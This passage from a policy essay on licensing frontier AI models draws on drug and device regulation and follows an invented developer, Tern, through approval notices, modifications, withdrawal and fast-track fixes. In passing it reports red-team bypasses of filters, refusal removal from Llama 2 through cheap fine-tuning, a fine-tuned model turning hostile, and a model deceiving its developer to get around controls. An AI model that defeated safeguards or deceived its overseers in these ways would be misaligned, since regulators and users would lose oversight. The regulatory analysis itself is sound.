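Some critics of approval schemes think disclaimers are pointless. They argue that when an agency with the power to refuse dangerous models approves a model, people will reasonably conclude that the agency considers it safe enough, whatever the disclaimer says.

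This is partly right. The SEC can truthfully say it hasn't judged an investment, because it doesn't judge investments. An AI agency whose standard was acceptable risk would have judged safety, and denying that would be dishonest. If the agency found that the benefits of Tern's model outweighed its catastrophic risk, it should defend that finding when something goes wrong, because a disclaimer that withdrew it would make the review worthless to the public.

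But the agency can still state what it didn't judge. For example, it may have studied cyberattacks for two months and never checked whether the model gives good medical advice. It can also publish its reasons and doubts, as the European Medicines Agency does. That agency publishes an assessment report for each medicine it reviews, and members of its expert committee who disagree with the majority can attach a signed explanation. Readers can then distinguish an approval with two dissents from a unanimous one, even though both let the company sell.

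Publishing doubts about a safeguard could show attackers where it is weak, so the agency would have to describe some doubts in general terms. Reviewers might also write more cautiously if they expected lawyers to quote them. Neither problem justifies hiding the fact that experts disagreed. The evidence from drugs suggests that openness would reduce misunderstanding but not eliminate it, and specialists who buy AI for hospitals or banks would probably benefit more than ordinary users.

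### A model approval notice

The FDA's older clearance letters to device makers are a useful pattern. One letter from the FDA states what the agency has assumed, namely that the company follows good manufacturing practice, and that inspectors will check this later. It also warns that clearance doesn't affect the company's other legal obligations. An AI notice could do the same in plainer language. This one uses the invented facts about Tern and assumes that the agency reran the tests that Tern had cut short:

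> **This model met the agency's requirements for limiting the risk of serious cyberattacks. The agency has not judged whether it is safe in other ways, and does not recommend it.** This approval covers version 4.2 of Tern's model, which customers may use through Tern's own servers for one year from 1 March. It does not cover any other version, or the model without its filters. In tests on 40 networks, the model broke into 9 with its filters off and none with them on. Outside testers spent 200 hours trying to get past the filters and succeeded twice. Tern fixed both faults, and the agency confirmed the repairs. The agency relied on Tern's own records of how customers used earlier models. It did not examine biological risks, privacy, or the accuracy of the model's answers. The agency does not know how well the filters will resist thousands of attackers over a year. One of its five reviewers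 would have refused approval for this reason, and the agency has published her opinion and its reply on its website. This approval does not replace Tern's other legal duties or prevent anyone from suing Tern. Describing it as a government endorsement is an offence.

The bold sentences come first because many people will read nothing else. The rest gives a specialist enough detail to disagree with the decision. A security manager at a bank might decide that 200 hours is too little for her purposes and wait for more evidence. She couldn't make that judgment if the notice said only "approved".

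Tern would still want something shorter for its advertisements. The law could require them to carry one set sentence, such as "Approved for cyberattack risk only; not a government recommendation", and a link to the full notice. That would prevent Tern from quoting the results with the filters on while omitting those with the filters off.

The agency should test the wording before using it. It could show the notice to 400 people and a plain "approved" label to another 400, then ask both groups whether the government recommends the model and whether it checked the model's medical advice. If a third of the people who read the notice still answered yes, the agency should rewrite it and test it again.

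## Conditions, changes and withdrawal after approval

The notice covers version 4.2 of Tern's model for a year, but Tern will probably retrain the model or give it new tools before the year ends, and customers may combine it with other software.

### Three changes to one model

In April Tern adds a tool that lets the model write programs, run them and connect to other computers without asking the customer. The weights haven't changed, so Tern still calls the model version 4.2, and someone reading the notice literally would think the approval still covers it. But Tern's filters check what customers ask and what the model answers, not the traffic its programs send. When Tern repeats the tests on the 40 networks with the filters on, the model breaks into two of them instead of none. The old approval should no longer apply after that result. The notice should have listed the model's tools as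 well as its version number.

In July Tern trains the model further on company accounts and calls the result version 4.3. The notice covers only the approved version, so Tern needs a new decision. A full review might waste time, because nothing about accounting suggests a risk of cyberattacks, but training can change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. A sensible rule would make Tern rerun the original tests on version 4.3 and require a full review only if the results got worse.

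In October Tern wants to publish the weights. The old approval doesn't cover the model without its filters, so the agency would need different evidence, showing what the model can do after someone deliberately trains it to be more dangerous.

Customers can also change what a model can do. If a customer links 50 copies together, the linked copies might get into networks that a single copy couldn't. Tern can forbid this and watch for it, but it can't apply for approval of a change it doesn't know about.

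### What triggers a new review

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature, and giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Tern's changes in April and October could count. It is less clear whether the July training would, because this definition covers changes in deployment and doesn't mention retraining. Elsewhere, however, the bill treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification. Officials would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

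The definition is also circular. A change counts only if it calls for a risk assessment, and the developer decides whether it does, in the way its own safety plan describes. If Tern decides that its new tool counts, it must publish the same kind of report as for a new model, but nobody has to approve the launch. For a very large developer, officials could also order an extra assessment by a private verifier.

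The EU AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which need a new assessment after any substantial modification. A change counts as substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the maker didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the act. A customer who makes such a change takes over the maker's legal duties, which partly solves the problem of changes the maker doesn't know about.

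For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power instead. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This threshold is easy to check, but it misses changes that need little computing power, such as Tern's new tool, which required no training.

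### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a better method for medical devices that contain AI. Under a law from December 2022, the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a manufacturer can file a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends that a plan contain:

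- a description of each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including the results they must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The plan for a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version, provided it finds at least 95% of the strokes in images from hospitals that supplied no training data. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can go to court to stop the sale of a device if its manufacturer departs from the plan. The agency also wants labels to warn users that updates may change how the device performs.

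King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes draft FDA guidance for devices in general, which says a plan should include "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test.

Lawmakers writing an AI statute could copy two of the law's safeguards. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a bad product approved by promising to improve it. Second, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a later device by comparing it with this one, the FDA must use the version it reviewed, not one since changed under the plan. This makes it harder for risk to increase through a series of small changes.

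| Rule | What triggers a new step | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A significant change in deployment that calls for a risk assessment | Publish a report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law, postponed) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Complete a new assessment |
| FDA rules for AI devices (in force) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | Apply to the FDA before making the change |

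A plan of this kind would suit Tern's July training. It could allow further training on office work, with no new tools, if the new version did no better at breaking into networks. The approved version broke into 9 of 40 networks with its filters off. If the plan allowed no more than nine in a repeat of that test, and each attempt had an independent 9-in-40 chance of success, an unchanged model would fail about 41% of the time by chance. Tern would therefore need many more attempts and a small margin above the approved version's rate. Tern also could not write a useful plan for a tool nobody has thought of yet, so advance approval works best for routine retraining.

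### The FDA's accelerated approval of medicines

Even when a regulator approves changes in advance, the product must already be good enough. Accelerated approval, which the FDA has used since 1992, instead lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it benefits patients. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025) explains that the agency relies on a measure that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be whether tumours shrink, rather than whether patients live longer. In return, the company promises to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

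The US health department's inspector general checked these promises in 2022 and counted 278 accelerated approvals. Companies had completed the trials for 139 of them, taking 48 months on average, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Another 35 approvals had been withdrawn, more than half of them since January 2021. The other 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had missed their original deadline (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2022). Four companies were more than five years late. A company already selling its drug has little incentive to hurry, according to ASBMB's *Will new FDA rules help dial back expedited drugs?*

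The FDA approved Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma, in February 2021. Later that year a trial found that patients who took it had "worse overall survival", according to the FDA, as quoted in Applied Clinical Trials. The manufacturer disputed the findings, and the FDA didn't complete the withdrawal until February 2024. The head of the agency's cancer centre called the process "arduous", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. Biogen abandoned Aduhelm, its Alzheimer's drug, before finishing the trial that might have settled whether it worked.

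In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Before then, an FDA official told RAPS, "we couldn't say no" if a drug met all the other criteria. The FDA can now also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue its trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure, though the public can still comment first.

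The early results are encouraging. Of the 11 novel products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one had a confirmatory study under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*. It's too soon to know how many of these studies will finish on time. The reform also doesn't stop the FDA from accepting weak evidence when it first approves a drug. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a 2025 review of 24 drugs, identified three that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers.

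A four-year trial would be useless for AI because Tern would have replaced the model long before the results arrived. But Tern can collect evidence much faster than a drug company. The agency could approve the model for three months and 500 customers while an outside team attacks its filters. Following the 2022 reform, that team should start work before the launch, and the approval should end automatically if Tern doesn't deliver the results.

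### Withdrawing a product that people depend on

When a regulator withdraws a product, the people who will lose it can object, whereas hardly anyone knows what they have missed when a regulator refuses one. In 2011, women with advanced breast cancer pleaded with the FDA to keep its accelerated approval of Avastin for their disease, although later trials hadn't shown that it helped patients live longer. The agency withdrew that approval in November, 16 months after its advisers had recommended doing so.

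AI users also get attached to products. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Businesses would have stronger reasons to object. If Tern's model runs a hospital's booking system and thousands of other products, an official who withdraws it will be blamed for the disruption that immediately follows, even though the attack she is trying to prevent may never happen.

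A regulator can sometimes protect existing users while keeping new ones out. In 2005, after the lung cancer drug Iressa failed to extend patients' lives in a large trial, the FDA mostly limited the drug to patients it already seemed to be helping. An AI agency could similarly give the hospital time to switch. But it couldn't safely do this for every customer, because the people a model endangers may not be the ones using it. The agency would do better to make Tern keep an earlier approved version ready, so customers could go back to it in an emergency.

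### Published weights cannot be recalled

A suspension order can stop a model that runs on Tern's servers, but it can't retrieve copies of the weights. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta never got the copies back. Once weights are public, the refusals that a developer trained into the model offer little protection. Later in 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of further training.

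Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would also cover modified versions of it and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Commerce Secretary decides otherwise. That would stop Tern from selling a slightly changed version under a new name. But the order would bind only Tern, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights in another country, and nobody could find all the copies.

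The agency should require a separate approval before a developer publishes weights, with stronger evidence than it needs for hosted access. But once weights are public, researchers can examine the model, hospitals can run it without sending records to Tern, and no government can switch it off for everyone, as happened with Fable 5. So the agency should first ask how much the release would add to what attackers can already get.

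If it would add a lot, waiting is valuable because Tern can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once it has. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has an unnoticed dangerous ability, which would cause $2 billion in damage if Tern published the weights, and that six months of hosted use would have a 60% chance of revealing it. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $60 million, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs the public less than that.

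### Expiry dates, stages and agreed stopping points

An expiry date requires the developer to show that its model is still acceptable, rather than requiring the agency to prove that it isn't. Under the EU AI Act, certificates from notified bodies last at most four or five years, depending on the system. That is too long for a frontier model, but annual renewals would be a lot of work. Six developers with four models each on sale would need 24 renewals a year, more than the 18 reviews CAISI could manage in the earlier estimate.

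The agency might also miss its own deadline. Under general American law, many federal licences stay valid after their expiry date if the holder applied for renewal in time. This protects customers from a slow agency, but it could turn a one-year approval into a permanent one. Congress could limit the extension to 90 days and give the agency enough staff to meet it.

Staged release lets a developer learn from a small number of users first. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. With a hosted model, Tern could instead add customers gradually. If the first customers use it 300,000 times without a serious failure, Tern can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind of use is below 1 in 100,000. This is a better test for accidents than for misuse, because attackers won't behave like carefully chosen early customers.

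Incident reports can reveal problems after the last stage. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it reasonably believed that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The definition covers:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them;
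- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Amazon's method of bypassing Fable's safeguards doesn't clearly fit any of these, although it led to an 18-day shutdown. An approval should also require reports of near misses, including every successful attack on a model's filters.

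Finally, an approval can state in advance what would suspend it. Tern might have to stop new sales if somebody gets past its filters and it can't close the gap within three days, or if its monitoring fails for more than six hours. Both sides would agree on these limits before an emergency, so Tern would know what it had to fix. Anthropic had no such list of limits in June. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would also have to state what would end them, but the developer would learn this only when the order arrived.

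### A fast track for safety fixes

Critics of repeated review argue that it would delay fixes for known weaknesses. Suppose attackers find a way past Tern's filters on Monday and Tern has a fix ready on Tuesday. If every change needs approval, the attackers could keep getting through for weeks. The decisions on repairs to English tower blocks that took 44 weeks make this a serious objection.

The usual reply is a fast track for changes that only reduce risk, which American drug and device rules already include. A manufacturer can make certain safety improvements to an approved device, such as a stronger warning or an extra quality check, as soon as the FDA acknowledges its application, without waiting for a decision. The manufacturer in *Wyeth* could have used a similar rule for drug labels.

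It can be hard to tell whether a change only reduces risk. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help its software detect attacks, and the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Anthropic's improved filter for Fable may also have done some harm, if the programmers it wrongly blocked were trying to fix security holes.

The fast track should therefore cover only changes that restrict the model, such as blocking a type of request, switching off a tool or shortening the time it can run. Retraining shouldn't qualify, even to make the model safer, because it can alter other behaviour. Tern could try the fix on a few of its servers for an hour, extend it to the rest, and notify the agency the same day. It would then have two weeks to file its test results, and the agency could order Tern to reverse the change. Tern also shouldn't be allowed to bundle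 a new feature with the fix, because it would then have a reason to present ordinary updates as safety updates.
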